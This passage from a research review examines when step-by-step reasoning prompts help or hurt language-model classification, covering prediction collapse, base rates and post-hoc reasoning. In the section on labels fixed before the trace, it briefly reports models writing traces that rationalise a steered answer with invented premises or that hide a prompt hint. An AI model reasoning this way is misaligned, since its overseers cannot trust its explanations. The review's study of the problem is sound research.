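| Accuracy, 2024 models | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
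| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Of the eight models tested on the grammar task with both prompts, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse with reasoning. All six models tested on the face task also did worse, although for one the difference could be due to chance. The study's best-known figure is a 36-point gap on the grammar task between OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, and GPT-4o with a direct prompt. That gap also reflects other differences between the two models, so the 23-point drop in GPT-4o's score when it was prompted to reason is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

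The third task tested labels with exceptions. A model labelled the same ten vehicles in repeated passes, with feedback after each guess, until it got all ten right in one pass or had completed 15 passes. One feature matched the label for 80% of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Switching from a direct prompt to reasoning raised the average number of passes from 2.9 to 12.5 for GPT-4o, from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

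With reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at eight vehicles out of ten, the number the general rule gets right, even though feedback from earlier passes had already put the correct labels in its prompt. When a strongly worded prompt told the model to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as without. Matching plates is easy to describe, so the errors here came from a tendency to use general rules rather than from difficulty putting the right method into words.

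On the other three tasks, the prediction from human psychology failed:

- **Contradictions.** People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of such statements, though it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%.
- **Tilting cups.** People judge better by imagining the movement of water in a tilted cup than by describing it. No model's accuracy changed significantly.
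- **Choosing a flat.** People who deliberate over a long list of features choose worse. Reasoning mostly helped the models, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% when one flat was clearly the best.

A human failure is a useful warning about models only if its cause also applies to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that models contain more knowledge of formal logic than the human participants had, have no experience of movement, and can access every feature in the prompt. They also concede that their changes to the tasks may have removed the effect.

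They checked whether luck could explain their result by drawing 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoning prompts. No sample had an average drop as large as that of their own 50 comparisons. The test overstates the certainty because it treats those 50 as independent, although they come from only six tasks. It still shows that the psychology literature led them to tasks with unusually large drops.

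*Mind Your Step* treats the loss of a learned pattern as a failure, but losing the pattern could be desirable when it is a prejudice. A later paper, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), starts from the possibility that tests of implicit bias also depend on implicit statistical learning, and reports that reasoning reduces the measured bias in some cases.

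In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue more generally that step-by-step reasoning works when each new token depends on only a little of the preceding text. A model can achieve this by regularly writing down a "state", a short summary that makes the earlier steps unnecessary. In algebra, the state is the current form of the equation. They trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations, and the versions whose traces never restated the equation did no better than one trained to answer directly. A face or a letter string has no obvious equivalent of the current equation, which may be why reasoning about it step by step helps so little.

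### Written rules and patterns learned from examples

Many classification prompts include labelled examples, and a model can pick up a pattern from them without stating it. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning interferes with picking up such patterns. They gave 16 models nine sets of problems in which a few pairs of inputs and outputs follow a rule and the model must produce the output for a new input. The problems included grid puzzles, lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Direct prompts beat reasoning prompts by an average of 5.1 points, or about 20% in relative terms. On the two sets where the number of examples could vary, the gap grew as the researchers added examples.

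Part of the harm comes from the distance a trace puts between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a number such as 200. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. In another test, they moved the model's own trace before the examples, so the answer again followed the examples directly. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of the direct prompt.

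On two of the problem sets, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm, not just the distance. When the researchers tested the two skills separately, models were worse at working out a rule from examples than at applying the correct rule.

Yet models often reached the right answer after writing down a wrong rule. To find out how, Zheng and colleagues counted explicit reasoning as successful on an item if the model's stated rule was correct, and implicit reasoning as successful if the same model solved the item with a direct prompt. Among the items that the model solved with a reasoning prompt, implicit reasoning alone succeeded 7.5 times as often as explicit reasoning alone on the number lists, and 3.6 times as often on one of the invented languages.

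They conclude that implicit pattern recognition continues during written reasoning and often leads to the right answer despite a bad rule. The evidence is indirect. A direct answer comes from a separate run, so it shows that the model can solve the item without a stated rule, but not that it did so after writing out its reasoning. A rule can also be wrong in general and still give the right output for one input.

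Longer reasoning brought little improvement. On three of the problem sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, averaged 26.5% with a direct prompt and about a thirteenth as many tokens. All these models date from early 2025 or before. If the loss occurs because models are weak at inferring rules, it should shrink as they improve at inferring them.

The results apply most clearly to classification prompts with many examples and a pattern that people could state but the model can't. They apply less clearly to ordinary text labels, because most of the problems required a whole grid, list or sentence as output, and the relative advantage of direct prompts was much smaller on text (10%) than on symbols (42%).

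### Stock arguments

Examples can also have too little influence. Annotators of emotions or moral values often share conventions that a model could learn only from their labels. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples with expert-written reasoning convey such conventions. They used social media comments labelled with seven groups of emotions and texts labelled with six moral values, such as care and loyalty. A text could have several labels.

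For one version of the prompt, the researchers then drew the text, reasoning and label of each example independently of each other, so that an angry comment might come with reasoning about gratitude and the label *joy*. This prompt still shows the model what kind of task it has, but not how annotators label a given text. The model's predictions with this prompt therefore estimate its *prior*, meaning what it would predict before learning anything from the examples. Its predictions with the intact prompt are the *posterior*.

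In the larger and more capable models, from the Llama 3 and GPT families, the posterior was closer to the prior than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues call this "posterior collapse" and say that these models have "reasoning priors". Posterior collapse is different from prediction collapse, because the model can still give different comments different labels, such as *anger* and *joy*, but those labels stay much the same whether the examples are sensible or scrambled.

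Human judges also found GPT-4o's reasoning traces relevant and reasonable for 95% of the emotion comments with intact examples and 89% with scrambled ones. For moral values, the figures were 99% and 81%. The models routinely missed sarcasm, but their traces remained coherent. A reader who checks only whether a trace makes sense would therefore accept many that lead to a label the annotators did not choose.

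This result calls for caution because each test used only 100 texts, and a model's predictions tend to resemble its other predictions more than they resemble human labels, which contain disagreement and mistakes. More importantly, the models were just as insensitive when the examples contained no reasoning. Prompts with and without reasoning also scored about the same, except that the smallest model did better on emotions with reasoning. Reasoning priors can therefore explain why reasoning doesn't improve agreement with human labels, but not why it would reduce agreement.

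Newer models show a milder version of the pattern. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the measured effects of 40 policies. Some effects were obvious ones that most people would expect, and others were counter-intuitive, such as day-care fines for late pickup that made parents arrive late more often. On questions with three options (increase, decrease or no significant change), a reasoning prompt raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious effects and by 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones.

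Reasoning helped on both the obvious and the counter-intuitive policies, so it did not push the models towards the conventional answer overall, but it helped less when that answer was wrong. The comparison rests on 13 obvious and 8 counter-intuitive policies, and the three people who checked this classification agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.32). Across all the prompts He tested, taking the majority answer over ten runs raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 72%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, also found stable errors in clinical inference, where six models verified the relevant facts with 92% accuracy but drew the right conclusion only 25% of the time.

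Some faults of this kind occur even without reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources, with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models responded to language that sounded methodical but treated specious numbers much like plausible ones, so thinking neither caused the fault nor corrected it.

### Labels fixed before the trace

If a model has in effect chosen a label before it writes anything, the label should be detectable at that point, and removing the written reasoning should not change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both predictions on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using four tasks with two labels each. One task, judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, resembles the subjective classification tasks people use language models for.

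A *probe*, a very simple classifier, used the model's internal activations from just before the trace began to predict the label that the model would eventually give. The last column of the table shows how well this worked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Average of five models | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Final label predictable before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
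| Anachronisms in statements about history | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on social acceptability, where the probe could predict the label almost perfectly, but it helped a lot on logical deduction, where the label was much less predictable.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of labels changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. A misleading trace, however, changed more than half of the labels on the anachronisms task in every model. So the label was predictable in advance, but a misleading trace could still change it.

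The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite label while it wrote, which often changed the answer. Some of the resulting traces contained invented premises, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The method had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and test, and the trace often justified the new decision.

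But a probe can succeed even if the model's answer isn't yet fixed, because the activations may represent a property of the text, such as rudeness, that the model then legitimately uses as evidence in the trace. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts like this rather than a stored answer.

### Difficulty and the influence of the trace

Whether a reasoning trace affects the answer depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) took correct answers with at least three reasoning steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

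| Wrong answers after an altered step | School maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the columns run from easiest to hardest, with accuracy without alterations of 87%, 75% and 58%. Because the kinds of alteration differed between datasets, Jia and Mu also applied the same kind to easy and hard problems. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained on the traces of a larger reasoning model, was much less affected by altered steps.

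The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and attributed 24% of Gemma's results on BBH to the altered step, compared with 44% by the automatic method. The human figure was still higher than for knowledge questions (15%) or school maths (none). BBH also includes a sarcasm task, where only 16% of altered steps led to a wrong answer. This suggests that a flawed step in a trace about sarcasm usually wouldn't make the answer wrong, though the evidence comes from one small model.

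Tests that cut the trace short show that difficulty has the same effect in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points and forced an answer. On knowledge questions, the forced answer usually matched the final one from the start. On graduate-level science questions, it matched far less often at first, but more often as the trace went on. Answers to knowledge questions were also detectable earlier in larger models than in smaller ones, so a large model may not need a trace for a task on which a small model does.

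How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared answers before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Reasoning changed the answer in 25% of cases in ordinary instruction-tuned models, 24% in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 65% in smaller models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces. Even when a trace changes the answer, it may not report the real reason. In some of these smaller models, traces led towards an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint.

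*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identified a weakness in many of these tests. Traces for maths problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads the trace may copy it. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such traces, the accuracy of a 3B Qwen model fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The effect nearly disappeared in a 32B model. Some of Jia and Mu's alterations also include an explicit wrong answer, so their results on small models may partly reflect copying. This objection applies less to their changes to single numbers.

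Garcia also found that fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early in the models' writing. Jia and Mu's finding that Gemma nearly always recovers from an altered step in school maths is compatible with this, because the model can ignore the altered step and still work out the answer in later steps. Recovery shows only that the answer didn't depend on the altered step.

When written reasoning carries information from one step to the next, it also carries mistakes. In the equation experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, the model that restated the equation after every step was more accurate under normal conditions. But when the researchers replaced steps at random with a probability of 30%, that model gave 190 correct answers, while the model that never restated the equation gave 428.

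Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. They note that a model occasionally changes a correct answer to a wrong one during this extra reasoning.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ most clearly in where they predict a loss of agreement and in what should happen if the trace is removed.

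| Explanation | Where reasoning should lower agreement | Effect of removing the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The category is hard to put into words | Faces, sounds and loose statistical patterns, with or without examples | The direct label returns |
| A written rule displaces a learned pattern | Only in prompts with examples, and more as examples are added | The direct label returns, but irrelevant text of the same length also does harm |
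| The trace follows a stock argument | Unusual cases, with errors in a consistent direction | The direct label returns, unless the direct answer follows the same convention |
| The label is fixed before the trace | Nowhere, unless the wording of the prompt changes the label | The label stays the same |

If a model chooses its label before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning only justifies that choice, its labels should match human labels equally often with a direct prompt and a reasoning prompt, unless the request for reasoning itself changes the choice. This is a real possibility, since asking GPT-4.1 for an explanation after the label accounted for about half of its loss in agreement on financial news.

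The loss in the grammar experiment could be explained equally well by a pattern that is hard to describe or, because the prompts contained 15 examples, by the distance and faulty rules that Zheng and colleagues describe. Having the models recite a sonnet before judging each string would help to separate the two explanations. The face task is stronger evidence that language itself can be the obstacle, because it involved no learning from labelled examples. The results for vehicles with exceptions fit the idea of a stock argument at least as well, since GPT-4o kept returning to a simple general rule even with the right answers in its context.

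The evidence is weaker for ordinary text classification. Reasoning lowered agreement on the sentences about companies, but neither a limit of language nor a displaced pattern explains this, because the sentences are easy to discuss in words and the prompts contained no examples. GPT-4.1's extra errors were mostly neutral sentences labeled positive, which would be expected if it relied on a stock argument. The unsupported claims in the clinical traces suggest that simple mistakes could also be responsible in some tasks.

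The most informative test would use only the items that a model labels correctly with a direct prompt and wrongly with a reasoning prompt. Removing the trace while keeping the request for reasoning would show whether the prompt's wording or the trace caused the error. Cox and colleagues removed traces only from answers that were correct with reasoning, and Jia and Mu also started from correct answers. Their experiments show how easily a trace can change a right answer, but not how often an unaltered trace leads a model away from the human label.

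## Collapse of predictions onto one label

When a reasoning prompt changes many of a model's predictions, the changes can be spread across different labels or go mostly to one label. Agreement with human labels can fall in either case, but in the second the model uses one label far more often than the data warrant. In the extreme case, called prediction collapse, the model gives that label to nearly every input.

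### Detecting collapse

The basic check compares how often the model gives a label with how often the label is correct. Suppose the model gives a label to a share m of the items, and only a smaller share b truly carry it. At least m − b of the items are then wrong, which sets a ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (m − b)

If a model labels 90% of tweets sarcastic when only 20% are, its accuracy can't exceed 30%, even if it labels the other 10% correctly. If its accuracy is close to that maximum, overuse of one label accounts for almost all the errors. A much lower accuracy means the model is also assigning labels to the wrong tweets.

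Any cut-off for the share of predictions that fall on the most common label is a convention, and it has to fit the task's base rates. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) sets it at 70% of predictions on one of four news topics. The paper also counts outputs outside the four labels separately. This matters because one model, Dream, produced only invalid outputs in some conditions, so its low rates for the four labels did not mean it was classifying well.

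A third comparison is with always guessing the most common label, which gives an accuracy equal to that label's base rate. A model can score below this without having collapsed, and a collapsed model may still have useful information about the items. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) therefore recommends checking the distribution of predictions before concluding from a near-chance score that a model lacks an ability, since adding a simple offset to its label scores sometimes recovers the ability.

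### A degenerate classifier

*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) shows the difference between a classifier that is often wrong and one that has almost stopped classifying. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that reads images and text, had to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt requested a probability for each type and ended by forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. The second omitted this ban but was otherwise the same. The third requested only the three most likely types, in order.

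The test set had 200 images of each of nine types, so always guessing the same type would give 11.1% accuracy. A perfect classifier would have a modal share (the proportion of predictions that go to the most frequently predicted label) of 11.1%.

| MedGemma-27B, 1,800 images | Accuracy | Modal share |
|---|---|---|
| Nine probabilities, with the ban | 18.3% | 81% |
| Nine probabilities, without the ban | 38.2% | 21% |
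| Three most likely types | 38.7% | 26% |

Without the ban, the model was wrong about most images, but it used all nine types and scored more than three times as high as a constant guess would. With the ban, it put 81% of its predictions on one type and never used two of the others. Putting that many predictions on one type limits accuracy to about 30% on this test set, and the model scored well below that. The contrast was similar on images from a different clinical site, where the most-predicted type received 76% and 26% of predictions under the two nine-probability prompts.

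In this case, predictions collapsed when the prompt included a sentence forbidding both reasoning and a chosen answer. MedGemma wrote 86 tokens per image with that sentence and about 480 without it, and much of the longer output discussed the types in prose. Raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 while keeping the sentence changed almost nothing. Because the sentence imposed both restrictions at once, the experiment can't show which one caused the collapse.

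The effect also depended on the model. The prompt with the ban lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 21 points compared with the three-type prompt, but it lowered the accuracy of three other models by only 3 to 4 points. One of these, Mistral-Small-3.1, was about as accurate as MedGemma with the three-type prompt, so weakness at the task doesn't explain the difference.

Sinhal and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain grey field. This can reveal an *answer preference*, a tendency to favour a label regardless of the evidence. With the three-type prompt, MedGemma almost always answered background 70%, fat tissue 20% and debris 10%, which is a sensible guess for an empty slide. With the ban, it assigned zero to all nine types on every call. It returned ordinary-looking probabilities when given random visual noise instead, so the zeros were a response to a featureless image and not to missing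 information in general.

### Sarcasm: working out the missing label counts

Most studies report accuracy and macro-F1 but not how often the model used each label. With two labels and a known base rate, readers can calculate this from the two scores. The sarcasm results in TextReasoningBench, by Guo and colleagues, are a good example because some of them are very low.

Their test set contains 1,400 tweets. *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives the split as 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic tweets, so 14.3% are sarcastic. A classifier that always answers "not sarcastic" would therefore have an accuracy of 85.7% and a macro-F1 of 46.2.

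Let A be the accuracy, F the macro-F1, b the base rate of sarcasm and s the share of tweets that the model calls sarcastic. The F1 score for a label equals one minus the number of errors involving it, divided by the number of times the model predicted it plus the number of times it was correct. With two labels, every error involves both, so the errors are 1 − A in each formula:

F1 for "sarcastic" = 1 − (1 − A) / (s + b)

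F1 for "not sarcastic" = 1 − (1 − A) / (2 − s − b)

Averaging the two gives the macro-F1:

F = 1 − (1 − A) / [(s + b)(2 − s − b)]

Solving for s gives:

s = 1 − b ± √[(A − F) / (1 − F)]

The minus sign applies because, in every case below where the two solutions differ, the plus sign would require the model to have found more than 200 sarcastic tweets. For Llama-3.1-8B with a direct prompt, A is 0.775 and F is 0.621, so the square root is 0.637 and s is 0.857 − 0.637 = 0.22. The number of sarcastic tweets the model found is then 1,400 × (A + s + b − 1) / 2, or about 97.

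| Counts implied by the published scores | Called sarcastic | Sarcastic tweets found (of 200) | Others wrongly flagged (of 1,200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, direct | 86% | 200 | 1,000 | 28.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, reasoning | 63% | 189 | 687 | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 82% | 198 | 949 | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 51% | 169 | 549 | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 22% | 97 | 212 | 77.5% |
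| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 57% | 192 | 605 | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 58% | 191 | 614 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning | 57% | 191 | 608 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 30% | 188 | 229 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 30% | 191 | 230 | 82.9% |
| Always "not sarcastic" | 0% | 0 | 0 | 85.7% |

These counts are approximate because the scores are rounded averages over five runs. They also assume that the scoring script read every output as one of the two labels.

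With a direct prompt, Gemma labeled about 86% of the tweets sarcastic, although only 14% were. It found essentially every sarcastic tweet, and its accuracy was as high as possible for a model that used the label so often. Reasoning made Gemma and Qwen overuse the label less, which explains much of their gain.

Llama moved the other way, from 22% to 57%. Its modal share fell from 78% to 57%, further from the correct share of 86% for this test set. The drop therefore doesn't indicate a recovery from collapse, since Llama's predictions had become more evenly spread and less realistic.

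Reasoning helped Llama distinguish sarcastic tweets from the others. It flagged 48% of sarcastic tweets and 18% of the others with the direct prompt, and 96% and 50% with reasoning. The gap between the two rates, calculated before rounding, grew from 31 to 45 points. Accuracy still fell by 21 points because Llama flagged tweets much more readily and sarcasm is rare in the test set. From the published scores alone, reasoning would appear to have made Llama worse at recognising sarcasm.

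With both the direct and the plain reasoning prompt, all nine models scored below the constant guess's accuracy of 85.7%. The large models called 30% to 52% of tweets sarcastic with a direct prompt and 30% to 51% with reasoning. Only GPT-5.2 ever beat the constant guess on accuracy, reaching 86.5% with the long form of reasoning and 87.4% with a method that combines reasoning fragments in a graph. Among the direct and plain reasoning results, only the direct answers of Gemma and Qwen scored below the constant guess on macro-F1.

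The models could not infer the base rate, which depends on how the dataset was made. Its makers asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets each. Sarcasm makes up 25% of the training set and 14% of the test set, and neither figure measures how common it is on Twitter. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt brought Qwen3-8B closer to the test set's rate. By the same calculation, the share of tweets it labelled sarcastic fell from 82% to 69% with direct answers and from 51% to 36% with reasoning.

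Voting over several traces, rather than using one, raised the share of Gemma's predictions that fell on one label from 63% to 74% but lowered Qwen's from 51% to 40%. Voting can make a collapse worse because it strengthens whichever label the model already favours on each tweet.

### Depression questionnaires and memes

In a test on depression, small models also gave inflated scores under a reasoning prompt. Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, had six models fill in the Beck Depression Inventory on behalf of Reddit users. The questionnaire has 21 questions, each scored from 0 to 3. For each question, a search program found the user's posts most similar to each possible answer, and the model chose a score based on those posts.

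With the reasoning prompt, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini tended to overestimate the scores and did significantly worse on three of the four measures than with the direct prompt. The larger models' results differed much less between prompts, and Qwen 2.5 showed no significant difference on any measure. The comparison covers only 20 users.

Ravenda and colleagues don't report how often each score was chosen, so the overestimates could reflect near-constant high answers or a modest upward shift. Because the scores are summed, even a modest shift can change a person's severity category. One extra point on each of ten questions raises a total of 20 (moderate depression) to 30 (severe depression).

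A full collapse would not be obvious from the severity measure either. Eight of the 20 users were severely depressed, so a model that rated everyone "severe" would put 40% in the right category. That is higher than the 35% Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in one of its reasoning configurations, though lower than the 55% scored by the best direct prompts.

The clearest case of a model giving nearly the same answer for every input occurred without a reasoning prompt. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* includes a test on 1,134 Arabic images labeled "propaganda", "not propaganda", "not a meme" or "other". Llama-3.2-11B answered "not a meme" for about 95% of the images, but only 57 (5%) had that label. This limited its accuracy to about 10%, and it scored 7.0%. With a reasoning prompt it scored 35.3%, still far below the 65.8% it would have scored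 by always answering "not propaganda".

Eight of the nine models scored below that constant guess without reasoning, and six did with it. Part of the improvement may come from models choosing the most common label more often. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 67.9% with reasoning, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.340 to 0.284, which is typical of a model that does better on the common label and worse on the rare ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy and macro-F1 both fell, with macro-F1 dropping from 0.350 to 0.290.

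The same paper's English memes have two labels, hateful and not hateful, so the calculation used for sarcasm also works here. Of the 2,000 test memes, 37.5% are hateful.

| Share of memes called hateful, implied by the published scores | No reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17% | 48% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 15% | 29% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 52% | 46% |
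| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 35% |

Reasoning moved all five models closer to the true rate, whether they started above or below it. Llama-3.2-11B overshot it, much as the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B did on sarcasm, but it had started so far below the true rate that it still ended up closer.

### How much evidence there is

There is little direct evidence that a reasoning prompt makes a model give nearly the same label every time. The two models reported to give one label more than 80% of the time, MedGemma on tissue and Llama-3.2-11B on Arabic memes, did so without reasoning, and both spread their predictions more widely when they could reason. The closest candidate for collapse with reasoning is Llama-4-Scout on the Arabic memes, whose accuracy was only two points above that of always guessing the same label. Its macro-F1 was 0.284, compared with 0.198 for the constant guess, so it must have used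 other labels correctly at least some of the time, but the paper doesn't give its label counts.

Predictions also tended toward one label in medical and moral decisions. The disease classifier described earlier answered "no" almost every time until it was given a reasoning prompt. In the scenarios about bending a rule, models mostly refused with either prompt.

There is better evidence for a weaker effect, in which reasoning changes how often a model assigns each label without making it give the same label every time. The shift can be large, as with Llama-3.1-8B on sarcasm, but its direction varies by model. It tends to be largest in small models and close to zero in GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini on the sarcasm tweets. Whether it helps depends on whether the model starts above or below the base rate.

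### Possible causes

No study discussed here isolates why reasoning shifts label rates, but several mechanisms are plausible and make different predictions.

A reasoning trace can work like a checklist that is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a model looks for five signs of sarcasm, such as exaggeration or a complaint phrased as praise, and labels a tweet sarcastic if it finds any one of them. If each sign seems to be present in 15% of sincere tweets, and the signs are independent, the model will wrongly flag 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, of sincere tweets. That is close to the 50% that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged with reasoning. Adding signs to the list would raise the rate.

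A checklist that requires enough signs needn't have this effect. Ravenda and colleagues also tried to identify depressed users in a group of 401, of whom 52 (13%) were depressed. When asked directly whether each user was depressed, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 30% of them, judging by its precision and recall. The share fell to about 23% when the model filled in the Beck questionnaire and the researchers applied the usual cut-off, and to about 8% with the shorter PHQ-9. The model answered the questions without written reasoning, so these results are evidence about checklists and cut-offs, not about reasoning traces.

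A related possibility is that the model looks for evidence of whichever label appears in the question. If asked "Is this tweet sarcastic?", it would look for signs of sarcasm, and sincerity has few signs of its own. This would explain why Llama identified nearly all the sarcastic tweets but also labelled half of the others sarcastic. It doesn't explain why reasoning made Gemma and Qwen label fewer tweets sarcastic, or GPT-4.1 label fewer memes hateful. One test would be to ask whether each tweet is sincere, which should shift Llama's answers towards "sincere" if the explanation is right.

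One result on images suggests that reasoning does not generally make models search for a "yes". *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the model InternVL3 had a false-positive rate of 6.0% when it wrote a reasoning trace and 13.1% when it did not. But the model determined when to write a trace, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

Training may also have made models more cautious about missing a depressed person or a hateful meme than about raising a false alarm. A reasoning trace that discusses the risks could then tip borderline cases towards the more serious label. The inflated depression scores fit this explanation, but the larger models barely showed the effect, and caution would not readily explain a collapse in sarcasm detection, where a missed case poses no obvious danger.

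The meme paper shows one way training can strengthen a model's bias towards one label. The researchers trained a model on unlabelled memes, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On the English memes, it then recognised more of the harmless ones (92.2%, up from 87.5%) but fewer of the hateful ones (64.4%, down from 72.9%). Those figures imply that the share of memes it labelled "not hateful" rose from about 65% to 71%, although only 62.5% belonged in that class. On the four-label Arabic set, the same training slightly improved recognition of the three rarer labels. The paper suggests that a small bias produces unanimous votes more easily when there are only two labels, and that those votes then reinforce the bias.

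*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* offers a different explanation for collapse under direct prompts. A direct prompt forces the model to express a whole chain of inference in a single label token, and the collapse occurs at that last step. Written reasoning spreads the inference over many tokens, so collapse should become rarer as answers get longer. The paper presents the link to reasoning prompts as speculative, but it fits the results for MedGemma and Llama-3.2-11B.

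Finally, the scoring script can create an apparent collapse. A script that searches for the word "sarcastic" will also find it in "not sarcastic", and a long trace is likely to mention both labels. Sinhal and colleagues compared a script that took the first match from an ordered list of tissue names with one that read the model's stated label. The two disagreed on only about 2% of responses in the full test sets, but the errors were lopsided. In one set of 515 disagreements, 393 were images that the model had labelled "background" and the first-match script recorded as "debris".

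Cut-off reasoning traces are a greater danger when missing answers count as a default label. With a limit of 256 tokens, about 10% of MedGemma's responses to the nine-probability prompt without the ban could be parsed, compared with 86% at 1,024 tokens. Sinhal and colleagues excluded another model because it used all 256 tokens for reasoning and returned an empty answer every time. If a script had recorded those empty answers as "no", all of that model's predictions would have appeared to collapse onto that label.

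The sarcasm formula can be used to detect some of these failures. With two labels and no invalid outputs, macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, because the expression under the square root would be negative. Gemma-3-4B with tree search has an accuracy of 21.8% and a macro-F1 of 22.7 on the sarcasm tweets, so some of its outputs were probably neither label. GPT-5.2's direct answers on the separate irony dataset also have a higher macro-F1 (85.9) than accuracy (85.4%), which makes its estimated rates on sarcasm a little less certain. Llama-4-Scout's scores on the English memes are impossible for a two-label classifier as well, since they imply a negative share of hateful labels.

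Invalid outputs don't explain every loss of accuracy. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tracked them separately as it added labelled examples to the prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy on a four-label image task without producing any invalid labels, so its errors were misclassifications that a more lenient parsing script could not have fixed.

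## Loss of graded scores and of annotator disagreement

A reasoning prompt can change a model's scores without changing its labels. A score is the probability the model gives a label, like the 0.58 for *sarcastic* in the first example. Scores let an organisation choose its own threshold. A forum that deletes posts automatically might act only above 0.95, while one that passes them to a moderator might act above 0.3. Scores also rank items, so a reviewer with time for fifty cases can read the fifty most suspicious. They can also describe how divided people are. If six of ten annotators call a tweet sarcastic, a score of 0.6 is more informative than the label alone.

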